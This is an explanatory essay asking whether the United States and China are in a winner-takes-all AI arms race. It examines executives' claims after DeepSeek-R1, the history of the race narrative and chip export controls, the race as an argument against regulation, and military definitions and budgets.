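# Is the United States in a Winner-Takes-All AI Arms Race with China?

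## What did defence-technology executives claim after DeepSeek?

Many American executives, officials and commentators call the rivalry between the United States and China in artificial intelligence (AI) an "AI arms race", and some add that it is "winner-takes-all". In an arms race, rival states build up military power unusually fast in response to each other. In a winner-takes-all contest, the leader gets nearly the whole prize. Shyam Sankar combined the two phrases in February 2025 when he was asked about DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese AI model. Sankar is chief technology officer of Palantir, an American company that sells data and AI software to armed forces, government agencies and businesses.

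### DeepSeek-R1 and the shock of January 2025

An AI model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text and code how to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Building one takes a great deal of compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models. Compute comes mostly from specialised chips, most of which are designed by the American company Nvidia. Washington has tried to hold China back by limiting its access to compute through export controls, which restrict the sale to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them.

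DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, worked under those rules. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which it said performed as well as o1, the newest "reasoning" model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT (DeepSeek, 2025). A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the training method in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They took an existing DeepSeek model, gave it problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded correct final answers. An early version learned this way without seeing any worked solutions, and its score on an American mathematics competition for school pupils rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

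R1 was also an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters. Under its licence, DeepSeek let others sell products built on R1 and invited them to distil it, which means training another model on its outputs to copy its abilities cheaply. DeepSeek had already made six smaller models this way. Customers could also rent access to R1 at a low price. OpenAI charged $15 per million tokens (fragments of words) that a user fed into o1 and $60 per million that it produced, according to VentureBeat's *Open source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1*. DeepSeek charged $0.55 and $2.19, about one twenty-seventh as much.

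The most widely repeated figure was DeepSeek's development cost. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek said it had spent only $5.6 million, while American companies were spending billions. Mariel Povolny, a researcher at Columbia University, thought the figure probably covered a single training run and noted that no independent source had checked it (*Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, 2025). DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives a smaller figure of $294,000, but this covers only the training that turned the existing base model into R1. It excludes the cost of the base model and of trial runs on a smaller model.

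On 27 January, a week after R1's release, Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value, the worst single-day loss on record for any company, and US stocks as a whole lost about $1 trillion. *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (Nolan, 2025) explains that stocks fell because R1 undercut the belief that better AI comes from more compute and more advanced chips. That belief supported Nvidia's share price. It also supported the export controls, since denying China the best chips makes most sense if those chips determine the outcome.

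DeepSeek's R1 model appeared to take Washington by surprise, according to Meyer (2025). President Trump, a week into his second term, called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry, but also described a cheaper way of building AI as "a positive". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had earlier said the United States was two to three years ahead of China, but after DeepSeek he spoke of a "turning point", according to The Diplomat's *US tech companies embrace AI arms race with China* (2025). The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 a "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that made Americans fear they had fallen behind.

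Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, disagreed with the Sputnik comparison. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* noted that the Soviet Union had built Sputnik largely without American help, whereas DeepSeek ran on American-designed chips, drew on American research, and then published its model for Americans to use. Atalan also saw AI as a contest of many rounds that no single feat would settle, but still called it a "race" and warned that the next Chinese advance might deserve the Sputnik label. By the end of January, people in Washington were mostly arguing about how to run the race, and few were asking whether there was one.

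### Sankar's answer to a shareholder

On Palantir's earnings call of 3 February 2025, Sankar answered a shareholder's question about how DeepSeek's new model, R1, would affect the company. According to the transcript in Fintool's *Palantir* (2025), he said R1 had confirmed that models were "commoditizing", or becoming interchangeable goods that compete on price. He then drew a lesson he considered more profound: "we are at war with China. We are in an AI arms race."

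The war Sankar described extends beyond AI. He listed China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the theft of intellectual property that followed, American deaths from fentanyl, the debts that poorer countries owe under China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, and the cutting of undersea cables. He also offered three pieces of evidence about AI. He called the engineering in R1 "exquisite" and said Americans should stop telling themselves that the Chinese only copy. He said DeepSeek had nonetheless stolen much of its ability by distilling American models. Finally, he said chip sales to Singapore had grown so fast that somebody was probably evading the export controls.

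Sankar concluded that the AI race was "winner take all", that winning it would take a "whole of nation effort" reaching well beyond the Department of Defense, and that "M Day was yesterday". M-Day is the military term for the day mobilisation begins.

The accusation of theft was plausible but unproven when Sankar made it. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that web pages in the training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. The paper denies that OpenAI's output was added intentionally, but only for the final phase of the base model's training. In January, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, had made a similar charge about chips. He told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which it could not mention because of the export controls, as Fortune (2025) reported. Wang introduced the number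 as "my understanding" and gave no source. If either charge is right, China's showing depended partly on American models or chips. That would make R1 weaker evidence of independent Chinese strength, but it would not show that R1 was a military project.

Sankar's answer also did not mention any Chinese weapon, budget or military unit. The military material on the call was American. Earlier, Sankar had described how Maven, a US military AI system that Palantir works on, had spread through the Army, the Air Force, the Space Force and several regional commands, with uses "throughout the kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. This shows the United States arming, but it does not show China doing the same, which an arms race would require.

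Sankar also said on the call that open and closed models were becoming more similar and that the price of running them was "dropping like a rock". Palantir had been predicting this for two years, and Sankar said R1 had turned a contrarian view into the consensus. But if models are converging and getting cheaper, having the best one is worth less each year, and it is hard to see what the winner of an AI race would gain. Minutes earlier, Ryan Taylor, the chief revenue officer, had told investors that "in this winner take all AI economy, Palantir leads the way". Taylor was describing a contest between companies rather than countries, in which the losers are other companies that sell software or fail to buy it.

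The two executives' claims may be compatible. Palantir sells the layer between the model and the customer, which it calls the "ontology". This is a structured description of an organisation's data and operations that lets an AI model act on them. If models are cheap and alike, whoever uses them best might gain the most, and the same could be true of countries. They would then be competing to adopt AI across their economies or armies, rather than to invent it. But Sankar did not say this. Listeners heard in the same answer that nations were in a winner-takes-all race and that models were a commodity, from a company that had earned about two-fifths of that quarter's revenue from the US government.

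### Wang, Karp and the chorus

Wang had used the language of war before the markets moved. On 21 January, the day after both R1's release and Trump's inauguration, he bought a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* telling the president that "America must win the AI war". The accompanying letter, which Scale AI published, says that the United States is in "a new kind of technological arms race". It does not name DeepSeek, but it argues that Chinese models were more than a year behind in 2023 and no longer are.

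The letter then sets out five steps:

- Spend federal AI money the way industry does, with about 60% going to compute, 30% to data and 10% to algorithms. Wang put the government's share for algorithms at roughly 90%. The letter also asks Washington to exceed China's spending on putting AI to use, which it puts at about ten times the American level.
- Set up a task force to review regulations that affect the AI workforce.
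- Make every federal agency "AI-ready" by 2027, chiefly by putting government data into usable form.
- Launch a plan for the cheapest energy in the world, to power AI.
- Regulate AI sector by sector, test frontier models, and have the government's standards institute develop the tests.

This war plan is strikingly civilian. Money from the first step could reach the Pentagon, which Scale already worked for, but nothing on the list is a weapon or a military unit. Most of it would be reasonable even for a country with no rival. Much of the plan's alarm comes from the tenfold spending gap, for which it gives no source, and the advice to spend more on data came from Scale, which sold data. The war language mainly affects the order of priorities. "Safety is not the number one goal. Leadership is the number one goal," Wang said in an interview for Semafor's *Scale AI CEO to Trump* (2025).

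A month later Wang made the same case in Doha, on the opening night of the technology conference Web Summit Qatar. Felix Salmon, a journalist at Axios, the American news outlet that ran the session, asked the audience to raise their hands if they agreed that America must win the AI war. Axios' *Global AI fight* (2025) reports that fewer than six people did, and that almost everyone else who voted disagreed. TRT World's *America's AI war* (2025), a hostile account from Turkey's state broadcaster, counted two hands. A show of hands is not a survey, and people outside both countries have an obvious reason to dislike a contest that treats their countries as territory to be won. The vote still gives some indication of how the slogan sounds in the countries it is supposed to win over.

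In Doha, Salmon asked Wang what exactly America was fighting for. Wang replied that nearly every country would end up building its AI on either an American or a Chinese "technology stack", the layers of chips, models and software that an application needs, and that each stack carries an ideology. Salmon brought up Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures of American surveillance and asked whether countries in the Middle East, Europe or Africa had a good option. Wang answered that American technology was better and closer to the values of free speech. His claim is about market share and influence in a world where both suppliers have customers. Qatar signed a five-year agreement with Scale the same day. Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025) reported that Wang left in June 2025 to join Meta, the owner of Facebook, which took a 49% stake in Scale in a $14 billion deal.

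Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, gave the bluntest version that June. After saying that AI was dangerous, Karp told CNBC that "there are positive and negative consequences, and either we win or China will win", as OODA Loop's *Palantir CEO Karp says AI is dangerous* reported. This leaves out a draw or a win by a third country. In August, Karp told Fortune (2025) that the whole country needed an "all-in effort", "or we will lose", and added that being far ahead "is often a danger zone". Being far ahead ought to be the safest position in a winner-takes-all race, so the warning makes sense only if the race is won at a finish line that nobody has yet crossed. By February 2026, Karp was stressing a different point, telling investors that China and America were the two places leading in the adoption of AI (Fortune, 2026).

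Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, called the American lead "extremely small" in March 2026 and attributed this partly to China's success in duplicating American models, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Palmer Luckey Warns US Lead Over China In AI Is ‘Extremely Small’*. Anthony Bak, who heads AI implementation at Palantir, gave a calmer description in *Understanding the AI Competition with China*, an interview for BENS, a group of business executives concerned with national security. He saw competition at every level, from raw material extraction to chips, models and the use of AI.

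Commentators went further than most of the executives. The Washington Examiner's *China must not be allowed to win the AI arms race* declares that "there is no second place" and disagrees with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who had said that it "does not matter" which country gets there first. Huang wants to sell more chips to China, so he has a commercial interest in playing down the race. Arena Magazine's *Welcome to the Everything Race* argues that the country that wins the AI race wins everything, because AI unlocks all other technologies. It also concedes that Americans may laugh at the DeepSeek scare in two years.

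### Four claims in one

Sankar's answer and most similar statements combine four separate claims: that both states are racing for the same thing, that the race is military, that the leader takes all, and that the nation must therefore mobilise. Different evidence bears on each claim.

Two states are in a race if they want the same thing and each hurries because the other does. Chinese plans, budgets and company strategies would support the claim that China and the United States are in such a race if they had the same aim as the leading American companies. Several of those companies say they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. The claim would be weaker if Chinese money went mainly into spreading existing AI through factories and ministries while American money went into ever stronger models. Wang gave evidence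 for both readings. In Doha, Wang cited a 2017 Chinese government document as proof that Beijing hopes to leapfrog the United States, but the spending gap in Wang's letter is in "implementation and adoption". Bak's description of competition at every level further complicates the question, since one country could lead in chips and the other in minerals or in the use of AI.

Whether the race is military depends on what the two countries' armed forces do. It would be confirmed as an arms race if military AI were growing unusually fast on both sides, in spending and in fielded systems, with signs that each side was responding to the other's decisions. If military AI grew at an ordinary pace, or if each side built it for its own reasons, the word "arms" would be a figure of speech. The distinction is hard to draw because the same model can serve a pharmacy and a targeting cell, so civilian progress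 also adds to potential military power. But if that potential were enough to make an arms race, a race in steel or mathematics would be one too.

Anyone who claims that the leader takes all needs to explain how. A lead might widen by itself, because better AI helps to build still better AI. The leader might reach a threshold beyond which it can stop everyone else, or early customers might find it too hard to switch suppliers. Evidence of any of these would strongly support the claim. Rivals who keep catching up, buyers who switch freely, and armies that can still deter an attack with second-best systems would count against it. R1 looks like an example of a rival catching up, since a trailing company matched a leading product and gave the result away. Someone who expects AGI soon can reply that the race is still at an early stage, and comparing current models will not settle whether they are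 right.

Facts about China alone cannot justify the call to mobilise. A national effort would also have to improve the American position at a bearable cost, and add to what companies were already doing, which was substantial. In the week of R1's release, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a data-centre project of up to $500 billion, and Meta raised its planned capital spending to $65 billion. The recommendation would fail if mobilising mostly caused China to speed up, or if it led both countries to cut corners on safety.

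Any of the four claims can be true even if the others are false. Two countries can compete hard for the same export markets without any military involvement. The nuclear arms race was military, but it ended in stalemate, as Arena Magazine points out. Taylor's winner-takes-all economy would have a winner even if China did not exist. Putting federal data in order may be worth the money whoever leads in AI. A country in a winner-takes-all arms race might still do better to negotiate than to mobilise.

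## Where did the idea of an AI race with China come from, and how has it been used?

American fears of losing an AI race to China go back to July 2017, when China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and sets three targets. Chinese AI should keep pace with the most advanced in the world by 2020, some Chinese technologies and applications should lead the world by 2025, and China should be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The State Council also admitted to large gaps, including a lack of original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

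### From Beijing's plan to a national commission

Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, summarized the plan for an American audience that November. He said China would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and "dominate the industries" by 2030, according to Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017). This overstated the Chinese text by presenting targets as forecasts, and a lead in some technologies as a lead in all of them. Schmidt disliked the phrase "arms race", though, partly because he thought it inaccurate to define AI as a weapon. Breaking Defense's *Our Artificial Intelligence Sputnik Moment Is Now* (2017) reported that Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, wanted Washington to respond at the highest level, as it had after the first Soviet satellite. The phrase "Sputnik moment"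 was used again in January 2025.

The plan's translators had published a calmer reading in August, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017). In it, Rogier Creemers called the plan "not a moonshot". He wrote that it had no single clear goal and mostly addressed domestic problems, such as the cost of healthcare for an ageing population. He thought it would be a mistake to see it merely as a bid for world domination. His co-author Elsa Kania pointed to the military passages, in which the planners wanted the armed forces to use civilian advances to support command decisions and equipment. The plan therefore gave American officials good reason for concern, but it did not support Schmidt's timetable.

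In March 2021, after the first of his dates had passed, Defense One (2021) reported Schmidt as saying that the United States was still ahead and that China was catching up. He was then chairing the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a bipartisan body of 15 that advised Congress and the president, with Work as his deputy. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, which introduced the commission's final report, Schmidt and Work wrote that America "must win" the AI competition with China. They called for "whole-of-nation action", a phrase that Palantir's Shyam Sankar nearly repeated four years later. They asked for $40 billion for federal AI research and perhaps $35 billion to revive American chipmaking, and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow. They wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. In his 2025 letter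 to Trump, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI set the same goal for every federal agency by 2027.

The commissioners were less absolute than many who later took up their language. They welcomed working with partners on projects such as vaccine research. They also advised against ending all research collaboration and technology trade with China, since doing so could be costly for Americans, the South China Morning Post reported. But they had turned a worry of technologists and defence planners into an official programme. Their recommendations included tighter export controls on chipmaking machines, and some people who worked on the report later took jobs where they could carry them out.

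### Winning by keeping chips from China

The US government had long been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in important technologies. In September 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, abandoned this "sliding scale" approach, saying it no longer suited the times (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). For foundational technologies such as advanced chips, he wanted "as large of a lead as possible". CSIS's *Seismic Shift* quotes that line as the key to the export controls that followed in October. CSIS judged that the controls were intended to slow Chinese development dramatically, if not freeze it. The administration tightened them in 2023 and 2024 (*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, 2026).

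One argument for seeking the largest possible lead became popular in Washington after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, officials and their advisers came to believe that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to have it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, perhaps permanently. If all three beliefs are true, delaying China by a few months could justify almost any sacrifice. However, ChatGPT came out a month after the first controls, so this reasoning probably explains their later tightening better than their origin. Sullivan had justified the new approach more broadly, on the grounds that so many things depend on advanced chips.

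Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued for the same policy from outside government. In a 2024 essay he proposed an "entente" of democracies that would build AI quickly while denying their rivals chips. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits in exchange for political reform. Countries that refused would face a superior military. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that year that the survival of the free world was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar investment in computing and energy. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI.

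In 2017 Sam Altman, who now heads OpenAI, warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that his organisation could keep up, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". Seven years later an American commission proposed that the United States start its own AGI project, modelled on the atomic bomb programme.

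Critics objected to the chip controls from the start. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* sets out their reasoning. Chinese chip designers could not win customers from Nvidia with worse chips, and could not improve their chips without customers. By banning sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, Washington would give those designers the customers they lacked. Critics who make this argument accept that there is a race, but think the United States could lose it by denying China chips. Under Trump, their argument became central to American policy.

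### Winning by selling to everyone

On his first day back in office, the same day DeepSeek released R1, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, said R1 proved Trump right to revoke it, because the order had held back American companies with no regard for whether China would do the same. In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. Its first line places the United States in a race for "global dominance in AI". *Winning the Race* calls for removing regulatory barriers, building data centres faster, discouraging states from regulating AI, buying more AI for the government and above all for the Pentagon, and spreading American technology as widely as possible.

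The federal government became more involved in the AI industry even as it reduced regulation. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, describes the government as now asserting influence over every layer of the industry in the name of winning, which moves it closer to the Chinese model.

On chips, the new officials reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Biden's officials. Sacks argued that America wins if "the world runs on the American technology stack". He preferred to have Chinese AI run on American chips than to give China every reason to make its own. Nvidia called export controls "misguided" and said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Phenomenal World (2025), a political economy journal, described this as a shift from guarding an American advantage in chips to exploiting it abroad. *America Can Still Lose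 the AI Race*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that poorly communicated controls had led other countries to push out American suppliers even where local products were not ready.

Supporters of the older policy continued to defend it. In January 2026 a witness from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, warned the House foreign affairs committee that "myths" were leading policymakers down "a losing path". The testimony was titled *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), language that either side could have used.

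Both camps want the United States to win, but they disagree about selling chips to China because they define winning differently. One camp thinks the winner will be whoever builds AGI first, so it sees every advanced chip sold to China as shortening the American lead. The other defines winning as having the largest share of the world's AI business, which means that withholding chips loses sales and helps Chinese competitors. Agreeing that the countries are racing therefore doesn't settle whether Nvidia should sell to China. That depends on how near people think AGI is and how much they think the first country to build it would gain.

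Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI under Trump, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". That view removed the main reason to deny China chips. But *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) notes that by September 2026 the White House was calling the technology it was discussing with Beijing "superintelligence", which means AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. If the administration expects superintelligence soon, it would need a new argument for selling China chips.

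Trump has mostly said that the AI race will have a winner without specifying what the winner wins, as in three remarks from 2026. "Whoever's number one is going to really win the race," he told CNBC in July, according to IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026). In Ireland in September, he said he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). Two weeks later, at the White House, he said the race would have only a winner and a loser, according to the Russian state news agency ПРАЙМ's *Трамп заявил, что США и Китай ведут гонку за лидерство в сфере ИИ* (2026).

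### The race as an argument against regulation

In Ireland, Trump was answering a question about whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. The day before, Amodei had published an essay urging companies to slow model development so that safety work could catch up. Altman endorsed it, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported more controlled development, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*. Trump cited the race as a reason to refuse a slowdown. He conceded that "we can put guardrails" but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces".

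The argument is older than the current technology. In 2018 senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. Zuckerberg, who had been courting the Chinese government two years earlier, warned them that limits on innovations such as facial recognition would leave Americans behind their Chinese competitors.

In 2024, the AI race with China became a campaign slogan against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Opponents also made several other arguments, so the veto does not show that the one about China worked.

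In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts that supporters warned America would lose the AI arms race to China without the ban. It did not become law. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race that year, and its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead". Different rules in each state may well be a nuisance for companies, but that would be just as true if China had no AI industry.

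The money then went into elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million to back friendly candidates. It opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two funds of its own. But the argument does not always succeed. California and New York have passed AI laws broadly in line with Biden's approach, according to CERRE.

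The idea of a race with China can be used to argue for many different policies. When the administration asked for comments on its Action Plan, OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in support of every proposal, according to the publication Transformer. OpenAI argued that beating China required, among other things, looser copyright rules for the data companies use to train their models.

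Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the general pattern the "Regulation Sacrifice". He asks whether dropping safety rules would help a country win the race, leaving aside whether the race is real. He argues that it would help only if extra speed produced a lasting lead, the rules slowed developers enough to matter, and the lead was worth more to national security than the protection the country gave up. Abiri thinks none of these is true.

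His case is uneven. He argues that a lead would not last, citing a gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. A supporter of deregulation could reply that so thin a lead leaves no room for delay. He acknowledges that much of the research on the cost of regulation concerns environmental law, and lessons from car exhausts may not carry over to AI. His strongest point is that being first to invent dangerous abilities, such as help with making biological weapons, gives little protection if they spread within months.

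People can believe in the race and still favour safety rules. Wang's letter on the "AI war" asked the government to test frontier models, and Amodei wants China kept behind but also wants AI companies to slow down. So deregulators can't rely on the race alone, and anyone who opposes a particular rule needs to show what harm it would do.

### Studies of the rhetoric

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, compared the Western story of an AI race with China with what Chinese officials and companies say and do. He concluded in 2025 that the story began as a fiction and largely remains one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him at length. In his view, the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies, and many of those who promote the story of a race between countries stand to gain from it. *When the chips are down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell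 and Hashim, traces how the story was used in testimony, advertisements and policy papers to argue for measures that companies wanted. The Transformer article is largely based on that work.

This method can show who used the argument, when and for what, but it is weaker at showing whether the argument caused a policy. If a company cites China when asking for a policy and gets it, officials may have wanted the policy anyway. Edelman, a speaker in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, doubted that the race motivates most American policy. He thought Americans rely on the idea too much because it is simple.

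Liu and Widder compared how four groups discussed DeepSeek in the months after R1's release: the US government, the Chinese state news site Xinhuanet, users of the American forum Reddit, and users of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Each group saw the Nvidia chips that trained R1 differently. US officials thought chips were leaking through export controls, while Xinhuanet's writers thought the US blockade had failed. Reddit users talked about Nvidia's share price. Engineers on Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on Nvidia's software.

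From this, Liu and Widder describe a loop in which officials cite the race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the results as proof of the race. Their best example is the chip controls. Washington allowed only weaker chips into China, a Chinese company did well with them, and American officials treated its success as a reason for more controls. The loop is real enough, but it doesn't mean the race exists only in talk. Two governments that restrict and spend against each other are competing, whatever started it. The forum users are also enthusiasts who chose to post, so they don't represent the public of either country.

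Their Chinese material also complicates a claim that Ó hÉigeartaigh makes elsewhere. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes him as writing that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Yet Xinhua celebrated R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that put China in front and left America following. The two are compatible only if his claim is read narrowly. Chinese state media do track who is ahead, but he finds little sign in China of the belief that one final invention decides everything.

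Other scholars have examined the language of the arms race. In *Yellow Techno-Peril*, McInerney draws on Asian American and Asian diaspora studies to analyse it. She finds older Western fears of being overrun by China and the myth of a "clash of civilisations", which makes peaceful alternatives hard to imagine. She interprets texts and does not measure how many Americans think this way, but her reading helps explain why speakers so often treat China as a single actor with a single plan. In *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, He and Heeks reviewed the academic and policy literature and found many ways to challenge the comparison with the Cold War.

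Critics questioned the motives behind talk of an AI race before any of these studies appeared. In 2019 the AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of large technology companies, noted that the most vocal supporters of an "AI arms race" came from the technology industry and the defence establishment, according to its *US-China AI Race*. In 2021 its researchers Whittaker, Ahmed and Kak described the race as a defence against calls for restraint. The institute's later *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the race "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it wins them government patronage.

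### Interests and evidence

The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Transformer reports that Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and that Scale AI received a $249 million defence deal in 2022. According to TIME, Wang told a House subcommittee the following year that AI was "China's Apollo project" and that China was spending three times as much on it as the United States. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing his essay. It now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy, chips and data centres, all of which would profit from the build-out he recommended.

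Nearly everyone's view of the race matches their business interests. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and says that selling them is how the United States will win. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants them to have fewer chips. Sacks has invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. The critics have ties too. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. The foundation also paid for some of the think-tank work behind the Biden controls and has close links with Anthropic. Transformer discloses this in the article.

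A motive to exaggerate doesn't show that any of them is wrong, but it is a reason to check their claims, and the checks give mixed results. The intelligence official who looked back on Altman's claim about a Chinese Manhattan Project thought it was a sales pitch. Wang's Apollo comparison is hard to reconcile with Creemers's reading of the 2017 plan, which found no single goal of that kind. Wang put the spending ratio at three to one in his testimony and ten to one in his 2025 letter. The second figure covers only spending on putting AI to use, so the two may not conflict, but neither is strong evidence without a source. On the other hand, China did publish a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and DeepSeek built a model that rivalled OpenAI's.

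Some of the people who made the security case had no obvious product to sell. Jason Matheny, one of the officials whose work led to the chip controls, had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford. Mike Gallagher, the Republican who chaired the 2023 hearing, feared that the Chinese Communist Party would use AI to perfect "a repressive totalitarian surveillance state" and export the model, as WisPolitics reported. Schmidt and Work had already called China's use of AI at home "a chilling precedent". They also worried that nearly all of the most advanced chips came from a single plant 110 miles across the water from China.

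NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* makes the central point that Chinese start-ups, research papers and telephone networks would not concern the commission as a security matter if China were not an authoritarian state that threatens American interests. That concern is reasonable, and it does not depend on AGI or on a single winner, because a hostile government with the second-best AI could still watch its citizens, attack computer networks and arm its drones. It is a good reason to protect chip supplies, keep military technology from the Chinese army and make the Pentagon better at using software, but a much weaker reason to ban state AI laws or loosen copyright rules.

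## Is there a military arms race in AI between the two countries?

Scholars of war use the term "arms race" more narrowly than the executives who warn of one. In 1958 the American political scientist Samuel Huntington defined it as a competitive peacetime build-up of weapons by two states or alliances, driven by conflicting aims or mutual fear. The strategist Colin Gray refined this definition in 1971, requiring that the parties see each other as adversaries, quickly add to or improve their weapons, and design their forces around what the other side has done and may do next.

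Both definitions require rival states that build up unusually fast in response to each other. The United States and China are plainly rivals, and could end up fighting over Taiwan. It is much less clear whether both are building up military AI unusually fast, and whether either buildup is a response to the other.

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, uses Michael Wallace's 1979 criteria for an arms race. Military budgets normally grew by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grew by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20 to 25%. Wallace also required that both countries' budgets surge at the same time and that their rivalry, rather than domestic politics, cause the surge.

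### Richardson's model

The English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson turned the idea of mutual response into mathematics between the world wars. In his model, x is one country's military spending and y is its rival's. The first country's spending changes over time according to this equation:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

The term dx/dt is the speed at which x is rising. The number k measures how strongly the country reacts to its rival's arms, and a measures how much the burden of its own spending holds it back. The last term, g, covers everything that would make the country arm even if its rival had no weapons, such as an old grievance or a war elsewhere. The rival follows the same rule with x and y swapped. In the simplest version, both countries have the same k, a and g.

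Suppose that g = 1 and a = 0.5, and that both countries start with no weapons. If k = 0.3, spending on each side climbs to 5 and stops there, because the pressure to arm (0.3 × 5 + 1 = 2.5) then equals the drag of the cost (0.5 × 5 = 2.5). If k = 0.6, the pressure always exceeds the drag, so spending keeps growing, passing 17 after ten units of time and 63 after twenty. Spending levels off only if k is smaller than a, meaning that the cost of keeping up outweighs fear of the rival.

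If k = 0, neither country responds to the other's spending, but spending on both sides still rises from zero to 2. Two countries can therefore build up their militaries at the same time without racing. We can't tell from rising budgets alone whether they are racing, so evidence about why each side is spending matters as much as the totals. The model is crude because it assumes governments react mechanically, whereas real ones can bargain or change their minds.

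### What the United States is spending

The Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 financial year, or 0.7% of its budget, according to an outside estimate that Scharre cites. Its budget request for 2026 was the first with a separate category for autonomous systems, mostly drones. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for these systems, including $9.4 billion for aerial vehicles, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*.

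The request for 2027 was far larger. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked for $58.5 billion for AI and the networks that connect sensors, commanders and weapons. It asked for another $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. Together, these slightly exceed its request for air power. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) introduces the computing plans with the words "to win the AI arms race".

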